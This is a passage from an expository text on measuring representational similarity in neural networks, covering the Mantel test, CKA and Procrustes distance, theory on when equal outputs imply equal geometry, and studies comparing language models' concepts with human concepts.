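If the six pairs were independent, two orders would agree this well or better by chance 12 times in 720, or 1.7% of the time. But each item belongs to three pairs, so moving the wolf changes three distances at once. The Mantel test, which *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) applies to RSA, accounts for this. The researcher shuffles the items' names in one system, which rearranges the rows and columns of its table together, and recalculates the correlation. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give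 a correlation at least as high as the real names do.

Four names can be assigned to four items in 24 ways. Two of these reach 0.89, the real assignment and one that swaps chair and table in system B. The p-value is 2/24, or 8.3%, which is above the usual 5% limit and about five times the p-value for independent pairs. With four items, even a perfect match would have a p-value of at least 1/24. With 20 items there are over two quintillion possible orders, so researchers try a few thousand at random. A low p-value shows that the match is probably not luck, but the match may still be weak or come entirely from a coarse division, such as the one between animals and furniture.

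### CKA and Procrustes distance

In RSA, the researcher chooses the distance and correlation measures, whereas two common alternatives fix them by definition. Both alternatives compare a matrix X of activations from one system with a matrix Y of activations from the other. Each matrix has one row per item, and each column is centred by subtracting its mean.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its most common form, linear CKA, is

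CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula has an equivalent in terms of tables. For each system, multiply every item's activation with every other item's, and with itself, as in a projection. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting tables, treated as long vectors. It runs from 0 to 1, and for the four items above it is 0.98.

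Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of activations until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining gap:

d² = smallest value of ‖XR − Y‖² over all rotations and reflections R

If one system has fewer numbers per item, we can add zeros to match the other. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) first scales X and Y to the same total size, so that d² lies between 0 (identical) and 2. For the four items, d² is 0.08. Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if one network is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first cannot be far from the third.

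The three measures ignore different things:

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance and Spearman's correlation | The order of the distances | Rotation, shifts, overall size, and any change to the distances that keeps their order |
| Linear CKA | Tables of products between items | Rotation, shifts and overall size |
| Procrustes, after centring and scaling | The activations after the best rotation | Rotation, shifts and overall size |

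Whether rotating the patterns of activity can change an RSA result depends on the distance used. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used one minus the correlation between two patterns. This distance depends on each pattern's own average, which a rotation can change, so the distance can change too.

An older family of methods, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), also ignores stretching along particular directions, which can be justified because the next layer of a network could undo any stretch. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that such measures give almost all arrangements the same score when activations have at least as many numbers as there are items, because stretching can then turn almost any arrangement into any other. This would happen in a study of 100 words in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation.

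"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also tested whether each measure could match corresponding layers across networks. It used ten image networks with the same ten-layer design, trained from different random weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and one version of CCA only 1.4%. The measures differed much less on transformers, where all of them did reasonably well and another version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA.

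CKA can be misleadingly high for small sets of items. If two systems each assign random activations of 4,096 numbers to 100 words, the CKA between them will be about 0.98. Random vectors with that many numbers are nearly perpendicular, so in both tables each word resembles only itself, and the tables look alike. RSA avoids this by leaving out each item's comparison with itself, and Klabunde and colleagues point to a corrected version of CKA for such cases. The inflation is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions. Large samples also help. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable scores.

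### Whether the scores follow what a network does

A useful measure should change when a network's function changes and stay much the same otherwise. Ding and colleagues tested this on BERT by deleting directions from its last-layer activations, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They measured how much they had to delete before the distance between the original and reduced activations exceeded the distance between two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

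CKA passed its threshold only after 97% of the directions had been removed. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed its threshold with about 85% of the directions removed, when the probe's accuracy was still 70%. PWCCA, a weighted version of CCA, passed its threshold with about 55% removed, when the probe's accuracy was 75%.

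CKA is not very sensitive to changes because it gives so much weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If activations in both systems spread a tenth as far along one direction as along another, the narrower direction counts for only a ten-thousandth as much. PWCCA was too sensitive, and measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

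Ding and colleagues then took large collections of networks, picked the most accurate network in each as a reference, and asked whether networks further from it in representation also differed more from it in accuracy. These are some of the Spearman correlations for language models:

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Film reviews, by probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
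| Starting weights and deleted directions | Film reviews, by probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Randomness in the final training stage | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Randomness in both training stages | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Randomness in both training stages | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row, on BERT's shortcut of relying on words that two sentences share, is the most interesting for predicting behaviour. A hundred BERT models did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs designed to make the shortcut fail. Distances between the models' representations, measured only on ordinary pairs, partly predicted which models would fail on the misleading ones. When the models also differed in their first stage of training, the distances predicted almost nothing.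 Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in those tests, or that the two sources of randomness are hard to account for together.

Scores can also change a great deal when function does not. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove what happens to linear CKA when someone copies a set of N activations and moves one of them further and further away. The CKA between the original and the copy approaches

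(1/(N − 1)) × (s/s̄) × √D

Here s is the moved activation's original squared length, s̄ is the average squared length, and D is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary. For 10,000 activations with D = 100 and an outlier that had average length before the move, this is 0.001. The other 9,999 activations have not moved relative to each other, and the next layer's output will not change if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move. RSA with ranked Euclidean distances would hardly change, since only 0.02% of the pairs include the outlier.

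The theorem also covers moving a whole group. If a flat boundary separates two classes, sliding them further apart parallel to the boundary lowers CKA, but the same classifier works as well as before. Davari and colleagues also developed a procedure that can raise or lower CKA without substantially changing what a network does. In the network with two numbers, for example, multiplying the unused dog number by ten leaves every label the same, but the CKA between the old and new hidden states is 0.71 if the four kinds of story are equally common.

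Naming a best measure is difficult because networks can differ in many ways, and a measure may detect only some of them well. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, therefore built six tests for 24 measures. One tests whether a measure can separate networks trained on correct labels from networks that memorised random ones. Another tests whether it can separate networks that rely on a planted shortcut from those that don't.

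### Choosing the activations

Researchers have to choose which activation represents a concept before they can use any of these measures. The word "bank" has different activations after "river" and after "savings". Putting every word in the same sentence keeps the context constant, but the results may depend on that sentence. Averaging over many sentences avoids this but blends the word's senses. For whole texts, researchers can use the last token's activation or the average over all tokens, and the ReSi tests include both.

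A second decision is whether to centre the activations by subtracting their average. RSA studies often use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, but this can hide differences when all the activations point in similar directions. For example, the activations (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.0002. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have the maximum distance of 2. Centring doesn't affect Euclidean distances, but it makes cosine distances depend on the full set of items in the study, so adding a few new words can change the distances between the old ones.

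The correct arrangement of the concepts is usually unknown, so nobody can tell which of these decisions gives the right answer. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, found an exception in vowels. Standard signal processing can recover the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract from a recording, and these place each vowel on a map that roughly follows the height and position of the tongue. They used RSA to compare this map with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. Trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, and simple spectral features, which involve no learning, had 0.85. Untrained networks with random weights reached 0.50, a correlation that would look respectable in many studies.

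The choice of layer made a large difference. A speech model may have 25 layers while the spectral features have only one, so reporting the best layer gives the model 25 chances at a high score. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that choosing the best layer accounted for 46% of the trained models' lead. They found the same problem with simple generated images, where the correct arrangement is known. The image network ResNet-50 scored 0.73 at its best layer, ahead of the raw pixels at 0.69, but only 0.61 when they compared all networks at the same relative depth.

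Nearly parallel activations also caused a numerical problem. In random networks and some late layers, the smallest cosine distances were around one millionth, so rounding errors determined their order. Recalculating with more decimal places changed one score from 0.79 to 0.89 but didn't change any of the study's conclusions.

### The noise ceiling

A model's activations are the same every time it reads the same input, but brain recordings and people's ratings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not match them perfectly. The noise ceiling estimates the best score a model could be expected to get. To find it, researchers can split the data in half at random, build a distance table from each half, and correlate the two tables. Since each table uses only half the data, they then correct the correlation r upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). If two halves of a set of ratings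 correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the full set is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

Khaous and Wisniewski use this reliability as the ceiling. Under the usual assumptions about noise, a perfect model could reach the square root of the reliability, which is 0.87 in this example. With either ceiling, a model that scores 0.7 against such ratings is much closer to the limit than it looks. For the vowel map, the reliability was at least 0.968 in every language, so noise could explain very little of the differences between models.

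A high ceiling doesn't show that the data are correct. If the software that measures resonances made the same mistake with every recording of a vowel, both halves of the data would contain the mistake and still match. The same can happen with ratings if all the raters misunderstand the question in the same way.

### Choosing the concepts

Khaous and Wisniewski found that the choice of vowels mattered most. They drew 500 random sets of five vowels from the 28 English vowel categories in their data and calculated how far one speech model led one set of spectral features on each. The average lead was 0.0545, but the leads on any two sets differed by 0.146 on average, so the spectral features must have led on many sets. The number of vowels had almost no effect on the average lead, which changed by only about 0.005 between five vowels and all 28.

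Larger sets gave more consistent results. The standard deviation of the lead fell from 0.144 with five vowels to 0.023 with 20. Some of that improvement is unavoidable, since any two sets of 20 drawn from 28 vowels share at least 12.

Scores also depend on how broad the categories are. Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 broader categories raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03. A study that compares broad categories, such as animals and furniture, may therefore make a weak model look almost as good as a strong one.

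By comparison, the choice between RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance had little effect on how the 27 representations ranked. The correlations between the three rankings were 0.94 to 0.97, though much of that agreement came from easy cases such as the random networks. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.91.

The study's title is too strong if the aim is to rank models rather than measure the gaps between them. In English, the rankings of those 16 representations from two random sets of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.84, higher than the 0.64 between RSA and Procrustes distance on the full set. With only five vowels in each set, the correlation fell to 0.31. These figures cover one language and one kind of concept, and words could behave differently. But anyone comparing models on a handful of concepts can repeat the analysis with other, equally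 reasonable sets to see whether the same model comes out ahead.

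## Theory: when similar behaviour implies similar representations

Two models may behave alike even if RSA finds that they arrange the same concepts differently, and a matching arrangement does not guarantee similar behaviour. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for a kind of network simple enough that they could describe every solution to a task.

### The same outputs from a different geometry

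Their networks have two layers and no nonlinear steps. A matrix of weights W₁ turns the input x into a hidden activation h = W₁x, and a second matrix W₂ turns h into the output. Now take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output becomes

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is the same as before for every possible input. The hidden activation, however, is now Qh, and Q can stretch, squash or skew the space.

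Suppose the input has two numbers, one for whether an animal has fur and one for whether it flies. A dog is (1, 0), a robin is (0, 1) and a bat is (1, 1). Both weight matrices start as the identity, so the network simply copies its input. Then let Q multiply the first hidden number by 10 and the second by 0.1:

| | Original network | After Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation for dog | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
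| Hidden activation for robin | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) |
| Hidden activation for bat | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Distance from bat to dog | 1 | 0.1 |
| Distance from bat to robin | 1 | 10 |
| Output for bat | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The bat starts equally far from the dog and the robin but ends up a hundred times closer to the dog. Swapping the 10 and the 0.1 would have put it a hundred times closer to the robin instead. Someone who looked only at the hidden layers might conclude that one network groups bats with dogs and the other with birds, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

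Behaviour can also change while the geometry stays the same. If we swap the two rows of W₂ in the original network, every hidden activation is unchanged, but the network now labels dogs as flying and robins as having fur.

A linear probe trained before the change by Q will usually fail afterwards, although a newly trained one will work just as well. When Braun and colleagues let a network's weights drift at random among solutions to one task, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working, even though the network still solved the task. Neuroscientists have recorded similar drift in animals' brains, and Braun and colleagues point out that it need not mean the brain's function has changed.

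### Solutions with a fixed geometry

Some solutions have much less freedom. Braun and colleagues sort the solutions with the lowest possible training error into four classes, according to what else they minimise. "Size" here means the sum of squared entries:

| Class | What else it minimises | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map, W₂W₁ | Almost any |
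| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | One, set by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | One, set by the training data |

In the last two classes, the hidden activations can still rotate or reflect, but this doesn't affect the distances between them. In the bat example, the squared weights add up to 4 in the original network and to about 200 after applying Q. The original has the minimum weight norm, and in every other solution with that norm the bat is equally far from the dog and the robin.

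Braun and colleagues showed how freely representations can vary in the other classes, using a network that learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy (a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable). They found a least-squares solution whose hidden activations form a picture of an elephant when displayed as an image. In minimum-representation-norm solutions, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar activations. In minimum-weight-norm solutions, the activations reflect both the hierarchy and similarities between the inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore fail to match perfectly under RSA, even when the task determines the geometry of each.

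Noise in the weights favours a fixed geometry. Suppose noise adds 0.01 to the weight from "flies" to the second hidden number. In the original network, the robin's score for flying rises from 1 to 1.01. After Q is applied, the same noise raises the hidden number from 0.1 to 0.11, and the next layer multiplies it by ten, so the score rises to 1.1. Braun and colleagues prove that the expected damage from weight noise grows with the size of the hidden activations plus the size of W₂, so the minimum-representation-norm solutions are exactly the most robust ones.

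Robustness to input noise and good performance on new data have no such effect, because both depend only on the overall map W₂W₁, which Q doesn't change. A network's test results therefore give no information about which of these geometries it has.

### Networks with nonlinear steps

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Most choices of Q then no longer work, but the example with the bat still does, because multiplying a number by ten before ReLU gives the same result as multiplying it afterwards. Duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also leaves the output unchanged. So does adding units with no outgoing weights, which, like the dog number in the two-number network, don't affect the output.

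Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image, though its predictions for new images may have changed. In a stricter test, they made only changes that preserve the output for every input or, in one case, for every input like those in the training data. Three of the four kinds of change made the networks more sensitive to noise in their weights, as the linear theory would suggest.

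Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, have since proved how far such changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. They measure a network's geometry by the dot products between its activations. In a wide enough ReLU network, changing the weights can bring the correlation between this geometry and any chosen one as close to 1 or −1 as desired, without changing the function. For 100 inputs, 4,949 hidden units beyond the minimum that the function needs are always enough, provided that no input is a weighted sum of the others with coefficients adding up to one. Under certain conditions, minimising the weights again singles out one geometry, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

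### Two meanings of "function"

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Braun and colleagues showed that identical hidden layers can go with different outputs. Their finding is compatible with the sufficiency claim because the two papers use "function" in different senses.

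For Braun and colleagues, a network's function is the output it actually gives for each input. Klabunde and colleagues also define functional similarity by comparing outputs. Almudévar and Ortega instead ask what someone could predict from the representations. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a task with correct answers Y if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

where I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about Y for someone who already has Z₁. The definition ignores the networks' own output layers. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input X in place of Y. If neither representation adds anything about the input, neither can add anything about an answer that depends only on the input, so representational similarity is sufficient. It isn't necessary, because two representations can contain the same information about the answer and differ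 in irrelevant details.

Three pairs of networks show how the definitions come apart:

| Pair | Same outputs? | Same information for a new linear readout? | Same distances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat network before and after Q | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bat network before and after swapping its outputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cheerful-or-gloomy network with and without its dog number | Yes | About mood, but not about dogs | No |

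Almudévar and Ortega also define versions of both kinds of similarity that count only information a given type of readout can use. Under these versions, the first pair is representationally similar if any linear map may be used to convert one set of activations into the other, but not if only rotation and overall scaling, the differences that CKA ignores, are allowed.

The study measures functional similarity in practice by stitching. A small layer is trained to convert one network's activations into a form that another network's later layers can use, and the score is how much of its accuracy the second network keeps. The study does this in both directions and uses the lower score, because a later layer may have lost information that an earlier one had. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks, almost all pairs with near-perfect representational similarity kept over 95% of the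 accuracy, but so did many pairs with low representational similarity. The study included no transformers and compared only networks of the same broad type.

Stitching is closer to decoding than to observing behaviour, since it measures what a representation could support once someone has trained a suitable connection.

### The last layer of a language model

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its last-layer activation and a vector for that token. Suppose two models with last layers of the same width give identical probabilities for every text. If each model's token vectors vary in every direction of the space, an invertible linear map turns one model's last-layer activations into the other's. This map can change the distances between concepts, but a linear probe trained separately on each model can read the same concepts from both.

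Real models never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. They measured closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They built pairs of models with unrelated geometries. As they lengthened the vectors g(y) from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a score that reaches 1 when a linear map relates the two sets of activations never rose above 0.001. This can happen because KL divergence gives little weight to answers that are very unlikely under both models, although the scores for those answers also help determine the geometry.

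Two image classifiers trained from different starting weights also had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but arranged their classes differently. The first placed trucks between cars and ships, and the second placed them between cars and horses. Each network had only two numbers in its last layer, which left little room to put every class next to all the classes it resembles.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) found, in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, that comparing logits, the raw scores a model turns into probabilities, is a better way to measure closeness. If two models' centred logits are close enough, some linear map must approximately turn one model's last-layer representations into the other's. A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if every probability exceeds some minimum τ. The squared distance between the logits is then at most 4(ln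 τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

The choice of measure matters when developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In tests on images, students trained to match the teacher's probabilities could lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher, but students trained to match its logits preserved those concepts much better.

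### Why hard tasks might force networks to agree

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so networks that solve hard tasks should resemble each other. They called this the contravariance principle. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi turn it into theorems about two kinds of alignment. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one has a counterpart in the other, up to scaling.

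In ReLU networks, weak alignment can imply that individual units correspond. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in the network's response where the unit's input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove it. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a ReLU step, their kinks must fall in the same places, so the units that produce them must correspond. This applies only to units whose input crosses zero somewhere in the data and whose output the next layer uses.

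Yamins and Nayebi therefore measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of units that a network of a given design must use in a layer to reach a given error. If the layer has d units and the two networks are weakly aligned on both sides of it, at least a fraction m/d of those units have a counterpart in the other network. In a layer of 1,000 units, this means at least 70% have a counterpart if the task needs 700 units, but the lower bound falls to 2% if it needs only 20.

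Another theorem assumes that two networks are weakly aligned at one late layer, as they would be if they had the same outputs. If the earlier layers are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates or cancels the work of others, then alignment at the late layer implies alignment at the layer before it, and so on back through the earlier layers. The exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights.

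The theorem assumes that training produces minimal networks and doesn't favour the exceptions. For networks that agree only approximately, the error can also grow with each layer back from the output. If it doubled at each of ten layers, the final bound would be 1,024 times looser than the first. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these factors for real networks.

Even perfect strong alignment doesn't guarantee a match under RSA, because one network may have more copies of a unit than the other, which changes the distances RSA compares. In transformers, individual components match inside the attention and multilayer perceptron parts, but the residual stream, where most studies look for concept directions, aligns only weakly.

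Theiss and colleagues object that if models grow along with the difficulty of their tasks, the range of possible solutions need not shrink. Yamins and Nayebi reply that what matters is the share of a layer's units that the task needs, and that having many parameters doesn't necessarily make this share small. They suspect that the share is often moderate or high, partly because language models keep improving as they grow. This improvement is weak evidence, since extra capacity can help overall without making most units in any one layer necessary. A better test would be to narrow or prune individual layers, retrain the model and see when its performance drops.

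### What this means for trained models

The proofs above show which geometries are possible, but training may reach only a few of them. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study deep linear networks placed between fixed matrices. Almost all perfect solutions are unaligned, for the same reason as in the bat example. But standard training, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, acts roughly like a mild penalty on large gradients. With that penalty, any two such networks learn the same representation at every layer, up to rotation and scaling, even if they differ in depth and see differently transformed versions of the data. The result requires prediction errors that don't depend on the input, and Ziyin and Chuang say their proof suggests at least six ways to break the alignment. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights,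 often pulls networks towards a different balance between layers.

Experiments also suggest that the representations of trained networks vary much less than they could. Wider networks can have more varied geometries, but when Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers with layers of 16 to 256 units, the wider ones had representations more similar to one another.

For large models, the safest inference is from different behaviour to different representations. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. For language models, the theorem about identical outputs covers only the last layer. Extending it to earlier layers, where most concept directions come from, is an open problem.

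The networks in the bat example agree on every possible input, but researchers know only that two real models agree on the inputs they have tested. Geometry may therefore still help to predict how real models differ on other inputs, as it did for Ding and colleagues' BERT models. Experiments are needed to show whether such predictions work for a particular concept and kind of behaviour.

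## Comparing models' concepts with human concepts

Many researchers hope models that arrange concepts as people do will also behave like people. They use tasks from psychology to find out how people arrange concepts.

### Five ways to measure a concept

For each of these tasks, researchers can either ask a language model the question and use its answer, or record the model's activations and calculate an answer from them.

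| Task | What a person does | Using the model's answers | Using its activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | Rates how alike a hammer and a saw are, often from 1 to 7 | Ask for a rating | Calculate the similarity of the two activations |
| Odd one out | Picks the least similar of three things | Ask for a choice | Find the most similar pair and reject the third item |
| Feature lists | Lists the properties of an alligator | Ask for a list | Look for directions or units that track the properties |
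| Typicality ratings | Rates how good an example of a bird a robin is | Ask for a rating | Calculate the similarity of "robin" and "bird" |
| Naming from a description | Reads "Earth's natural satellite" and answers "moon" | Check the word | Record the activation just before the word |

Similarity ratings fill in a distance table directly, but 1,854 objects make 1.7 million pairs, and raters may have different kinds of similarity in mind. In the odd-one-out task, the third item provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might put them together if the third item is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

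Feature lists show why two concepts are alike, but people leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) therefore asked GPT-3 to list the features of 30 reptiles, amphibians and tools, and then asked it about every combination of concept and feature. This raised the number of matches between concepts and features from 786 to 7,845. Typicality ratings distinguish better from worse examples of a category, and asking for the name that fits a description avoids ambiguous words such as "bat".

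If people have stable concepts, different tasks should give much the same arrangement of those concepts. Suresh and colleagues tested this with feature lists, similarity ratings and choices of which of two words is closer to a third. They scored the agreement between each pair of tasks from 0 to 1. People's scores were 0.96, 0.84 and 0.72, even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other answers from Americans. For GPT-3, the score was 0.72 between feature lists and choices, but below 0.5 between similarity ratings and either of the other tasks.

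Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have no coherent core of concepts behind its answers. A simpler explanation is that it was bad at using a seven-point scale. Its similarity ratings also matched people's answers poorly (0.14 to 0.51), while its feature lists matched them well (0.78 to 0.89). Either way, a researcher who used only one of the tasks could have concluded that GPT-3's concepts were very similar to people's or hardly similar, depending on the task.

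### Odd-one-out choices for 1,854 objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects in THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. The collection allows 1.06 billion possible triplets, so each model judged a sample of about 4.7 million, the same number of judgements that researchers had already collected from 12,340 people. Gemini saw photographs, as the people had, while ChatGPT read the objects' names and short definitions.

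To find out what the choices depended on, Du and colleagues used a method called SPoSE. It gives each object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero, and adjusts the weights to predict the choices. For objects i, j and k with weights x, the probability that i and j stay together is

P(i, j together) = e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ))

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, and the weights are (1, 0) for tomato, (1, 1) for milk, (1, 1) for wine and (0, 0) for table. When table is the third item, tomato and milk are grouped together with a probability of 58%. When wine is the third item, that probability falls to 21%, and milk and wine are grouped together with a probability of 58%. One set of weights can therefore account for choices that change with the context.

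Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that earlier researchers had found in people's choices. The dimensions predicted 57% of ChatGPT's choices on new triplets, 63% of Gemini's and 64% of people's, compared with 33% for guessing. The highest accuracies possible (the noise ceilings) were 65%, 74% and 67% respectively, because both the models and people sometimes gave different answers to the same triplet.

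Many of the dimensions were easy to name, and the models shared several with people, such as animals, food and electronics. 31 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's 66 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is far more than chance would produce with 1,854 objects, but two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance, so many of these matches may be weak.

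People also relied on colours and shapes, with dimensions such as "red" and "tubular" that had no close counterpart in the models. The models had narrower categories, such as headwear and livestock. ChatGPT probably differed from people partly because it was given definitions, and a definition of a fire engine may not mention that it is red. But Gemini saw the photographs and still had no dimension for any particular colour.

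### Matches in the activations

Researchers can also look for human-like concepts without asking the model to compare anything. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used the naming task with LLaMA3-70B, a base model. Each prompt contained example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. The model named 80% of the THINGS objects correctly after one example and 89% after 24. The researchers took the next-to-last layer's activation at the final arrow as the model's representation of the concept.

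They compared these activations with two older kinds of word embedding, which are lists of numbers that don't change with context. FastText gives each word one vector, learned from the words that occur near it. Sense vectors represent each meaning of a word separately and also draw on WordNet, a database of word meanings.

| Human data | LLaMA3-70B | FastText | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
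| Odd-one-out choices (correct predictions) | 52% | 43% | 50% |
| Categories such as food and animals (correct) | 91% | 78% | 85% |

The language model's lead was clearest on the similarity ratings. These came from a test that separates similarity from association, which embeddings learned from neighbouring words tend to confuse. Coffee and a cup, for example, are associated but not similar. On the odd-one-out choices, disagreement between people limited the accuracy a model could reach to about 68%. The language model closed 56% of the gap between chance and that limit, and the sense vectors closed 48%.

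Activations also contained finer gradations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues placed animals on a scale of size by subtracting the activation for an ant from the one for a whale and comparing other animals' activations with the difference. Across 52 combinations of category and property, the median correlation between these positions and people's ratings was 0.82. However, the prompt had asked the model to rate each animal's size, so the activation may mostly have contained the rating the model was about to give.

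Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, studied individual neurons in three Pythia models. For each concept, they used 400 sentences that mentioned it and 1,000 about other concepts, all written by another language model. They scored each neuron on how well its activity separated the two sets. A neuron counted as an expert on the concept if it scored above 0.5, compared with about 0.29 for a random neuron. They measured the similarity of two concepts by dividing the number of experts they shared by the total number of distinct experts on either concept. If "dog" had 100 experts and "cat" had 80, with 60 in common, the similarity would be 60/120, or 0.5.

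For 1,000 pairs of words, this overlap correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.70 in the model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 in the one with a billion and 0.79 in the one with 12 billion. Agreement between people was 0.84. The similarity of the words' last-layer activations never correlated with the ratings above 0.25, but each activation came from a single word, while the experts came from hundreds of sentences. Averaging the activations over the same sentences would have been a fairer test.

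Sentences about dogs and cats also share words such as "pet", so some of the overlap may come from the sentences. They can't explain the whole result, because the correlation was not significant after the first training step, when the weights were still almost random.

The expert neurons also reflected the hierarchy between categories and their members. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons that were experts on all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts on "animal". When Fedzechkina and colleagues matched "animal" with groups from randomly chosen categories, the figure was 8%. Across ten categories matched with their own members, the figure ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not switch any of these neurons on or off, so they did not test whether the model uses them to treat dogs as animals.

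### Smell, touch and movement

A language model can read about the smell of a rose but has never smelled one. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales measured general properties, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. Six measured how much people experience it through a given sense, including awareness of the inside of the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on text and images.

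For each scale, Xu, Peng and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than the people agreed with each other. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that it did:

| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7 scales) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

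This test is fairly easy to pass, because a model that gives typical ratings can agree with individual people better than they agree with each other. The failures on the senses and movement are therefore more informative than the successes.

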